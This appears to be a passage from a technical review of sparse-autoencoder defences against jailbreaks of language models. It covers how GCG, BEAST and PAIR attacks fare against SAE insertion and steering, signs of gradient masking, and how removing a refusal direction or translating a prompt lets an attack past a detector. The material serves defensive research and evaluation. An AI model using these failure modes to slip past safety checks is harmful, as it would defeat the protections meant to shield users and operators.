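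Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for silent features without deciding in advance what each feature stands for. They gave a language model examples of text on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the feature fire. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested scored high on interpretability. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

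Human judges called 79% of the new texts that failed indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so the texts themselves don't explain the failures. Most interpretable features are reasonably reliable, but a defender can't tell from a label which ones aren't. The test also excluded almost four-fifths of the sampled features because they were too rare or often failed to fire on shortened examples. A defence against an unusual threat might need one of those rare features.

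### A new seed gives a different list

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features had a match in SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so one SAE can lack a concept that another SAE learned from the same data.

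The picture looks better in a larger set of runs on a smaller model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their rule for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because it compared only the decoder directions. They also compared types of SAE with the same number of features:

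| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained (%) | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

ReLU gave by far the most reproducible features but left the largest error, so a defender who wants stable features may have to accept less control over the activation as a whole. More training didn't eliminate the instability for TopK, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

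Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs often seem to describe the same region with different axes.

A list of feature numbers works only for the SAE it came from, so the defender has to repeat the selection after retraining the SAE. A shift along many features may carry over well, because it depends only on their combined direction, but if the defence clamps a single unstable feature, that feature may have no counterpart in the new SAE. Since these tests measured importance on ordinary text, a feature for a rare kind of attack would also have looked unimportant.

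### Readings that change with the wording

Feature readings can change even when the meaning of the input hardly does. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the input shifted the readings considerably, while the outputs of linear probes on the model's own activations barely changed. This comparison favours the probes, because the input changes were designed to shift SAE features, not to fool a probe.

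Replacing a single word with a synonym, a harmless edit, also reduced the overlap between the most active features before and after by about 30%. However, it did not switch on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected. A detector that only checks whether a few strongly active features are on may therefore be less affected by ordinary rewording than one that compares whole codes.

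### Keeping or dropping the error

A defender who clamps features also has to decide what to do with the error $e$. Keeping it protects utility, but the defender then has no control over what the error carries into later layers.

The insertion defence of Saiyed and colleagues drops the error, which closes that route. The defender still doesn't have full control, because 0.9 of the component along $d_3$ in the example comes from a feature that nobody clamped. Dropping the error also changes the activations on harmless prompts.

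It is hard to predict how much this will reduce the model's utility. O'Brien and colleagues saw only small changes on MMLU and GSM8K when they inserted an SAE into Phi-3 Mini. Published fidelity scores can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their SAE with 16 million features, but the scale's zero point is the model's performance with the whole activation set to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. They prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as well as the model with the SAE inserted.

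A compromise would be to remove only the error's component along the clamped direction. In the example, this subtracts $0.6 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$ from the error and leaves (−0.16, 0.12). The activation changes less than if the whole error were removed, and its component along $d_3$ still falls to 0.9. This helps only if the harmful information lies along a direction the defender already knows. A gate could also make dropping the whole error do less damage, because only flagged prompts would run on the approximation.

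### Larger SAEs and different training

Larger SAEs leave less of the activation unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the model's predictions came steadily closer to the original ones as the reconstruction error fell. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the remainder $r$ stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, so all the improvement came from the predictable part of the error.

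Widening an SAE also makes several of the other problems worse. Absorption becomes more common, SAEs trained from different seeds share fewer features, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width in all seven SAE designs they compared. A wider SAE is therefore a better choice for a defence that drops the reconstruction error than for one that relies on a single feature.

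Another remedy is to train the SAE on the kind of text the defence has to handle. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes how to fine-tune a general SAE on a small collection from one area, such as toxic text, so it learns concepts that are rare elsewhere. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies refusal with an SAE trained on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful. This SAE has 12,288 features, about a tenth as many as the larger SAEs in the CC-Delta tests, so it would also need less compute to run.

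The features may reflect the make-up of the training set. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes a jailbreak guardrail with its own SAE. Of the 134 features with rich content, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, a category that made up a large share of the training prompts. Many features mixed several meanings, which made it hard to write clear safety rules. The training data may not be the only cause, because this SAE works on the first block of the model, where little of a prompt's overall meaning may be available. Still, a defender should balance the categories as well as the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A specialised SAE may also reconstruct everyday text less well, which matters most if the defence drops the reconstruction error.

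The usual reconstruction loss treats two errors of the same size alike, even if only one of them changes the model's answer. End-to-end training, the subject of *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), judges the SAE by its effect on the model's predictions instead. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the loss as

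$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y,\, y),$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction, $\hat y$ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and KL measures how far apart the two are. That paper's own proposal is the reverse, which is to adapt the model to a finished SAE.

End-to-end training takes more compute because every step runs the rest of the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tests a version that needs less compute, adding the KL term only for the last 5% of training (25 million of 500 million tokens).

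Training of this kind should help whether a defence keeps the error or drops it, because the error would contain less that affects the answer. But the loss is averaged over the training text, and a concept that appears in one in a million documents of ordinary web text hardly changes that average, so it seems sensible to include safety-relevant prompts. Absorption would probably remain too, because a merged direction gives the same predictions with fewer active features.

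### Testing whether the features are enough

A defender can also test whether the chosen features contain enough information for the decision at hand. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, developed such a test for a controller that has to help, ask for clarification or refuse. They compare the controller's average loss, $R_{\text{fitted}}$, with the lowest loss possible given full information about each request, $R_{\text{full}}$, and split the difference:

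$$R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_Z^\star - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D} - R_Z^\star)}_{\text{restricted rules}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{fitted}} - R_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{imperfect fitting}} .$$

Here $R_Z^\star$ is the loss of the best rule that uses only the selected features, and $R_{\mathcal D}$ is the loss of the best rule that the controller can learn. A better controller can reduce the last two terms, but only different or additional inputs can reduce the missing information.

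Li and Shen illustrate this with two requests to SmolLM2, a small open model. Both fall under the same policy, and neither request activates either of the two selected SAE features. The losses come from human ratings, and lower is better.

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
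| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller with full information would help with the first request and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that receives only the two features has to treat both requests alike. Its best option is to refuse both, which raises the average loss by 0.2625, to 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration after looking at the data. Over their full sets of 80 and 96 test cases, the missing information raised the average loss by between 0.03 and 0.12, even when the controller also received the text of the policy.

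The test applies to detectors and gates, which make a decision from the code, but it does not show whether a clamp would change the model's behaviour. Two on/off features are also a very narrow input, and a gate that uses the exact values of a hundred features would probably lose much less information. But more detailed inputs make the test harder to interpret. With exact values, almost every recorded request has a unique code, so a rule could simply list the right decision for each one. The measured loss of information would then be zero, but this would not show that the features are adequate for new requests. Li and Shen warn about this problem, which makes the test better at showing that a set of features is inadequate than at showing that it is good.

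## Does the defence hold when the attacker adapts?

A test on a fixed list of prompts measures how often an attack works on average, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose a defence stops 95% of the prompts on a list, and every new prompt an attacker writes has the same 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

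This attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An adaptive attacker does, so the later attempts should do better than the early ones.

Testing on a fixed list of prompts also favours the defence, because people usually prepare those prompts on an undefended model. For example, a gentle clamp on Phi-3 Mini stopped most such prompts, but a similar clamp barely affected PAIR.

The tests below use the black-box attack PAIR and two white-box attacks, GCG and BEAST. GCG and BEAST both add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request, but BEAST uses the model's output probabilities instead of gradients.

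### SAE insertion under GCG and BEAST

In April 2026, Saiyed and colleagues published the most direct test of SAE insertion against an adaptive attacker. They inserted a ready-made SAE into a middle layer of each of six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and attacked each model with about 218 harmful requests per condition. They sent some requests without a suffix, some with a suffix optimised on the undefended model, and some, as the adaptive attack, with a suffix optimised on the model with the SAE in place.

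The median attack success rate (ASR) across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% under GCG and from 19.35% to 9.7% under BEAST. However, the paper describes these figures in two ways. One caption presents them as the result of transferring suffixes from the undefended model, while the main text says that the suffixes were optimised on the model under test. The results for each model, in the appendix, give these medians:

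| Attack | Undefended (%) | Defended, transferred suffix (%) | Defended, suffix optimised on it (%) | Headline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2 | 13.85 | 20.0 | 55.0 → 19.05 |
| BEAST | 19.35 | 10.15 | 9.7 | 19.35 → 9.7 |

The headline figure for BEAST exactly matches the result for the directly optimised attack. The GCG figure is also much closer to the direct attack's result, although it differs from the appendix by one or two points. The headline figures therefore seem to describe an adaptive attack, which makes them stronger evidence than results from a transfer test would be.

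The medians hide large differences between models, shown here for GCG:

| Model | Undefended (%) | Defended, no suffix (%) | Defended, transferred suffix (%) | Defended, suffix optimised on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
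| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On Gemma-2-9B, suffixes optimised on the defended model had an ASR of 38%, compared with 9% for transferred suffixes. Testing only transferred suffixes would therefore have overstated the defence's robustness. The gap was smaller in a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the defended model had an ASR of 38.2% for directly optimised suffixes and 32.4% for transferred ones, compared with 58.8% for the undefended model.

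A real attacker would use whichever attack works best. If we take the highest defended figure in each row, the median is 25.0%, compared with 53.2% for the undefended models. On this measure, insertion cuts the ASR by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, depending on the model, whereas Saiyed and colleagues claim a reduction of "up to 5×". A factor of about two is still a substantial gain for a method that doesn't require choosing features or training the model.

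On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR rose with insertion, from 18.8% to 26.1% for requests without a suffix and from 12.4% to 17.0% for requests with BEAST suffixes optimised on the model under test. With 218 requests, chance could account for much of either rise, but it's also plausible that the reconstruction leaves out something this model uses to refuse.

The BEAST results are weak evidence in any case, because BEAST suffixes made attacks less successful on average even without a defence. On the undefended models, requests with a BEAST suffix succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for the same requests without one. The suffixes lowered the ASR on four of the six undefended models.

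Insertion gave clearer protection against attackers who prepare suffixes on a different model. GCG suffixes made on one model had a median ASR of 8.75% on other models when none were defended, and 2.65% when all were defended.

### Sparsity and depth

If forcing activations through a sparse code is what stops the attack, a sparser code should stop more of it. Saiyed and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B with five SAEs at layer 20:

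| L0 | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, transferred GCG suffixes (%) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

The trend is clear, though weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256. But all these suffixes were optimised on the undefended model. A sparser code usually changes the activations more, so a suffix tuned to the original activations is less likely to keep working. The same trend might not appear if the attacker optimised a new suffix for each SAE. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Gemma-2-9B, where the direct attack did much better than the transferred one.

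The defence also depends on the layer where the SAE is inserted. On Gemma-2-9B, transferred suffixes had an ASR of 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 0.0% at layer 7 but 59.6% at layer 23, slightly above the undefended model's 58.8%. Late insertion therefore does little, perhaps because the suffix has already had most of its effect by then. Earlier insertion isn't always better, though, as the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B was 31.6% at layer 3, much higher than at layer 7.

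The choice of SAE can matter as much as the layer, so a defender can't assume that a result for one SAE will hold for another. In the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, transferred suffixes succeeded 22.5% of the time with an SAE of about 65,000 features at layer 19. In the layer experiment, they succeeded 0.5% of the time with an SAE at the same layer that came from another collection and had about 131,000 features.

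### Does the SAE only hide the gradient?

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes an attacker's gradients less useful without removing the prompts that would get past it. The attack then fails, but a better search could still find those prompts. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that masking doesn't explain their results, because gradients pass through the SAE and the attacker has full access to them.

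That argument is incomplete, because a gradient can pass through an SAE and still be a poor guide. For an SAE with ReLU, the effect of a small change in the activation on the reconstruction is

$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h} = \sum_{i:\, z_i > 0} d_i\, w_i^{\top},$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row for feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Only active features appear in the sum. With an L0 of 11, the gradient for a typical token of Gemma-2-9B passes through about 11 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. An inactive feature contributes nothing, even if a slightly different prompt would activate it. JumpReLU adds a further problem. With a threshold of 0.3, a feature whose encoder sum rises from 0.29 to 0.31 jumps from 0 to 0.31, and the gradient gives no warning of the jump.

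The measurements fit this concern. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE raised the loss that GCG minimises from 0.82 to 1.08. The cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80, which Saiyed and colleagues interpret as a sign that the search stagnates. It could stagnate because few working suffixes exist, which would be real robustness, or because the gradients no longer lead to the suffixes that do exist.

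One way to tell these explanations apart is to look for working prompts by other means. On Llama-3.1-8B, requests without any suffix succeeded 26.1% of the time against the defended model, while requests with a suffix optimised directly against it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. For at least 12% of the requests, GCG therefore ended with a worse prompt than the one it started from. On Llama-3.3-70B, suffixes optimised on the undefended model succeeded 18.1% of the time against the defended one, compared with 5.5% for suffixes optimised on the defended model itself. An attack with more information should not do worse, so the search probably failed on these two models. On all three Gemma models, the direct attack was the strongest, so there is no similar sign that the search failed.

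Saiyed and colleagues compared GCG runs of 500 and 1,500 steps on 50 requests, and report that the defence held up. But for the defended models, they give results only for suffixes optimised on the undefended ones. The ASR of those suffixes fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma-2-9B and stayed at 34% on Llama-3.1-8B. A longer search on the undefended model gives an attacker no new information about the SAE, so this comparison is weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

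The paper also reports results for suffixes optimised on the defended models, but only when used against the undefended ones. The extra optimisation steps raised the attack success rate on the undefended models from 32% to 38% for Gemma and from 24% to 64% for Llama, so the search on Llama clearly hadn't finished after 500 steps. The paper doesn't report how often the longer-optimised suffixes worked against the defended models.

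Gradient masking can't explain the transfer results, because those attacks never used the defended model's gradients. These results show that insertion disrupts existing suffixes, which helps against an attacker who copies prompts from elsewhere.

### What the graders measured

Saiyed and colleagues also sent 1,500 ready-made prompts from three collections to the models, and graded the replies in three ways:

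| Grader | Undefended, mean ASR (%) | With SAE, mean ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| WildGuard | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 96.0 | 96.9 |

The HarmBench classifier labelled about a third fewer answers as harmful. WildGuard showed a reduction within the margin of error, and the refusal check showed none. If the SAE helped the models to recognise attacks, they should have refused more often, but they kept answering at the same rate. Some answers may have become safer, and others may have become less coherent or relevant.

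A utility test would help to separate these cases, but Saiyed and colleagues report no benchmark of harmless tasks and no measure of over-refusal. They describe a trade-off between defence and utility across layers, but they measure "clean" behaviour by the ASR on harmful requests without a suffix. This is another safety measure, and a model that produced nonsense would score perfectly on it.

The loss of utility may well be small at a moderate L0, as it was for Phi-3 Mini, but it is likely to be larger at an L0 of 11, where the defence looked strongest.

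### CC-Delta against PAIR

CC-Delta defends a model by adding a fixed vector built from selected SAE features. Assogba and colleagues tested it against PAIR, an adaptive attack allowed up to twenty queries, and reported a full set of utility measurements. The table gives safety scores out of 100 (higher is safer) at different limits on utility loss. Each limit is the largest loss, in points, allowed on any single utility measure.

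| Model | Undefended | CC-Delta, limit 10 | CC-Delta, limit 25 | CC-Delta, limit 50 | CAA, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 77.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 88.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 89.4 | 27.5 |

At a limit of ten points, CC-Delta scored 63 to 74 against the fixed set of jailbreaks but only 25 to 36 against PAIR. The undefended models also did much worse against PAIR, so the defence still added 6 to 19 points. But the defended models' scores against PAIR are too low to call any of them safe.

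More protection comes with a larger loss of utility. At a limit of 25 points, three of the four models scored above 60, but average utility fell by 8 to 13 points. CC-Delta also beat CAA, the comparable method without an SAE, on every model at the 10- and 25-point limits, so the choice of features seems to matter under adaptive attack too.

The comparison somewhat favours both steering methods, because the defender in effect chooses the best setting for each limit after seeing how the attack performs, whereas a real defender has to choose beforehand. Assogba and colleagues don't say clearly whether they ran PAIR again for each setting. If they reused prompts from another setting, the attack was less adaptive than its name suggests.

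OpenAI's Moderation API, an external filter applied to the model's replies, gave safety scores of 36 to 43 under PAIR. On all four models, these were higher than CC-Delta's scores at the ten-point limit, the strictest of these limits. The filter changes the model's answers only by blocking them, but Assogba and colleagues didn't count any harmless replies it may have blocked by mistake. CC-Delta can reach much higher scores if the operator accepts a larger loss.

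PAIR doesn't test what an attacker could do with the model's gradients or with knowledge of the vector. CC-Delta computes $h' = h + v$ with the same $v$ for every input, so

$$\frac{\partial h'}{\partial h} = I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The shift can't mask gradients at the layer where it acts. To a gradient attack, the defended model is just another model with one extra constant, and nothing in the method makes the search itself harder. GCG might still find fewer working suffixes if the shift makes refusal more stable, but Assogba and colleagues ran no gradient attack. The white-box stress test of Cui and colleagues, which usually restored behaviour that a clamp had suppressed, is a reason not to assume that the defence would hold.

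### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, so that it gives the right answer in spite of them. In general form, with model weights $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ of limited size,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\ h + \delta)\Bigr].$$

Finding the inner maximum takes a lot of compute, because the trainer has to run an attack at every step. R2D2, which uses GCG during training, needs about 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes per step, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning.

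Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace that search with a single fixed perturbation. At each layer, they compute a "refusal feature", which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Their method, ReFAT, doesn't use an SAE.

Yu and colleagues first compared the refusal direction with the effect of four kinds of jailbreak, all of which moved activations towards the harmless side. When they reset the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, previously successful attacks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction therefore looked like a way to imitate a jailbreak with little computation.

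During training, ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the activations on some of the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the activations change as the model learns. It also trains on ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. This adds about half a forward pass of compute per step, and the finished model runs without any intervention.

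The table gives ASRs averaged over three graders. "Refusal training" uses the same data without removing the direction, and LAT is the latent adversarial training from the CC-Delta comparison.

| Model | Version | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Refusal direction removed (%) | MMLU (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
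| | Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| | LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 58.9 | 92.4 |
| | Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 58.2 | 88.4 |

ReFAT cut the ASR of GCG and PAIR by half or more with very little loss of utility. Refusal training alone did almost nothing against GCG on either model, so the gain comes from training with the refusal direction removed. The over-refusal figures may be optimistic, because the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. The result with the direction removed is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because ReFAT trains against that same perturbation. A harder test would search for the perturbation that does the most damage to the model after ReFAT training.

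The attacks that still worked point to a gap of that kind. Some GCG prompts made the trained Llama model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues note that the prompts used to compute the refusal direction contain little of either, and they suggest using a more varied set of prompts.

A defence published in July aims to train even fewer weights. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, leave the model frozen and train a small edit at one layer:

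$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ span a small subspace of the activation space. The edit replaces the part of $h$ in that subspace with a learned value and leaves the rest unchanged. This resembles clamping a few features, except that training chooses the directions and the new value depends on the input. To save compute, the trainer searches for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed.

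On average, this took 29.6% less compute per training step than LAT. When Llama-3.1-8B classified film reviews as positive or negative, the edit cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 15%, compared with 2% under LAT. It required training a number of weights equal to less than 0.01% of the model's total. All the tests were on classifiers, which give one label per text, so they don't show whether the edit would stop a model from writing harmful answers.

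Two findings should still be useful to someone building a light defence. On the small model Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the defence edited only the last token, and 26% when it edited the last 20. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the last one, so correcting a single position isn't enough. The quality of the training attack also matters. When He and colleagues removed a quarter of the feed-forward neurons at random instead of the least important ones, GCG beat the resulting defence 95% of the time. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed high, so a defender who checked only accuracy would have missed the weakness.

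The results on Qwen-2.5-3B are another reason to try more than one attack. Random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time against the low-rank defence, compared with only 26% for GCG. He and colleagues suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards one of the two labels.

In SAE defences, adversarial training may fit most naturally at the gate, since the gate is a classifier. Training it on activations perturbed to lower its score would address the weakness noted in *CLEAR*, and could take little compute if the language model stays frozen. But the perturbed activations would have to resemble those that real prompts can produce. These experiments did not combine either ReFAT or the low-rank defence with an SAE, so the benefit is still a guess.

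### An evaluation protocol

In a convincing test, the defender first fixes every setting, including the layer, features, strength and gate threshold. Testers should then attack the defence twice, once with the black-box access that users of a hosted model have, and once with white-box access that includes the SAE and all the settings. The white-box test estimates the worst case for a hosted model, since its settings might leak or attackers might practise on a similar open model. It doesn't realistically represent attacks on an open model, because anyone running the model can switch the defence off.

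The testers should state their budget in queries, optimisation steps and compute, and report the attack success rate (ASR) on the defended model as the budget grows. If the ASR is still rising at the largest budget, the final figure understates the risk. They should also test requests without a suffix and prompts transferred from the undefended model. If an optimised attack does worse than either, that suggests gradient masking or a faulty attack, and the testers should then try a search that doesn't depend on gradients.

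The best summary counts a request as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{a \in A}\ s_{n,a},$$

where $s_{n,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $n$, and 0 otherwise. This can be much higher than the ASR of the strongest single attack. For the defended Llama-3.1-8B, the three GCG conditions gave 26.1%, 22.5% and 14.2%. The combined figure could be anywhere from 26.1%, if the same requests succeeded each time, to 62.8%, if they never overlapped.

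The number of requests limits what a test can detect. If the true ASR is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points with 218 requests and 11 points with 50. Even if no attack succeeds on 218 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, which matters for a model that receives many attacks.

At least two classifiers should grade the answers, and people should check a sample, especially where the classifiers disagree. Each grader's results should appear separately, because averaging 16%, 41% and 97% would hide how much the graders differ. Incoherent replies should have their own category, as in the tests of REINS, so that a broken model isn't counted as a safe one.

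Utility has to be measured with exactly the settings used under attack, including any gate. If the ASR is measured at one strength and MMLU at another, the two results describe different defences. The utility tests should cover at least knowledge, instruction following, fluency on harmless prompts and over-refusal.

Finally, people who didn't build the defence should try to break it. In all four studies in this section, the researchers who proposed or studied the defence also chose the attacks and decided when to stop. Outside testers have less reason to stop early, and they may know attacks that the designers didn't consider. Saiyed and colleagues have released their code and data, so another group could start with the missing test, a GCG attack of 1,500 steps or more that is both optimised and scored on the model with the SAE.

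## Do simpler tools do the same job?

Each part of an SAE defence has a simpler alternative that works directly on the model's activations, without an SAE. A linear probe can replace the detector, and the difference between two average activations can replace the steering vector. Training an SAE for Gemma-2-9B takes around $10^{20}$ operations, so it is worth training only if it works better than these alternatives. For detection it usually doesn't, and for steering the results are mixed.

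### Detecting harmful requests

A linear probe scores an activation with one weighted sum, $s(h) = u \cdot h + c$, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $u$. An SAE detector instead adds up a few chosen features $T$ with weights $a_i$. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, an active feature has the value $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, so the detector's score is

$$\sum_{i \in T} a_i z_i = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in T,\ z_i > 0} a_i w_i\Bigr) \cdot h \;+ \sum_{i \in T,\ z_i > 0} a_i b_i .$$

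This is also a linear score, but its direction depends on which features are active. Both detectors take very little compute to run. The argument for the SAE is that its directions come from concepts the model uses. A detector limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and therefore handle unfamiliar attacks better.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this argument. They trained detectors of harmful intent on activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests inside jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless requests that looked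 harmful.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where they had expected it to have an advantage. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

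Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Its AUROC was lower than the ordinary probe's by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, it would score a harmful prompt below a harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the ordinary probe. This suggests that the reconstruction error contains information relevant to harm, and that losing it weakens detection most when the attack is new.

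The probe's near-perfect score comes from one model and one task, and nobody optimised the test prompts to fool the probe. An operator also can't tell from a high AUROC how many harmless prompts a given threshold would flag.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered far more tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects ranging from grammar to news headlines, and trained classifiers mainly on Gemma-2-9B. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's original activations.

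When many methods are compared, some SAE classifier will beat the others on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored only that method on the test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options and compared the average test scores. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE classifiers lowered the average test score slightly.

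Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no meaningful average gain when training data were poor, as they usually are for a new kind of attack. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, sets with 5% to 95% positive examples, and sets with up to half of the labels wrong. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression.

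A feature for the phrase "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire at all on the French phrase. A weapons feature with the same weakness would miss a harmful request if someone translated it.

The classifiers also worked better with more selected features and with higher-L0 SAEs. But Saiyed and colleagues found that inserting an SAE stopped more of the transferred attack suffixes when its L0 was lower. A defender who wants both detection and insertion may therefore need two SAEs.

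### A better baseline shrinks the gain

The classifiers so far use only the last token, but signs of harm may appear anywhere in a prompt. An Anthropic team had earlier taken each feature's highest value over the whole prompt and reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

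They then gave the baseline a way to use the whole prompt as well. For token activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, this classifier computes

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}\; (v \cdot h_t),$$

where the learned vector $q$ sets how much each token counts and $v$ does the classifying. With this option available, the SAE share of wins dropped to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this as a pattern that recurred throughout their project: promising results for SAEs disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

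These tests may not be fair to SAEs. In an exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not give better classifiers. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task still counts against SAEs.

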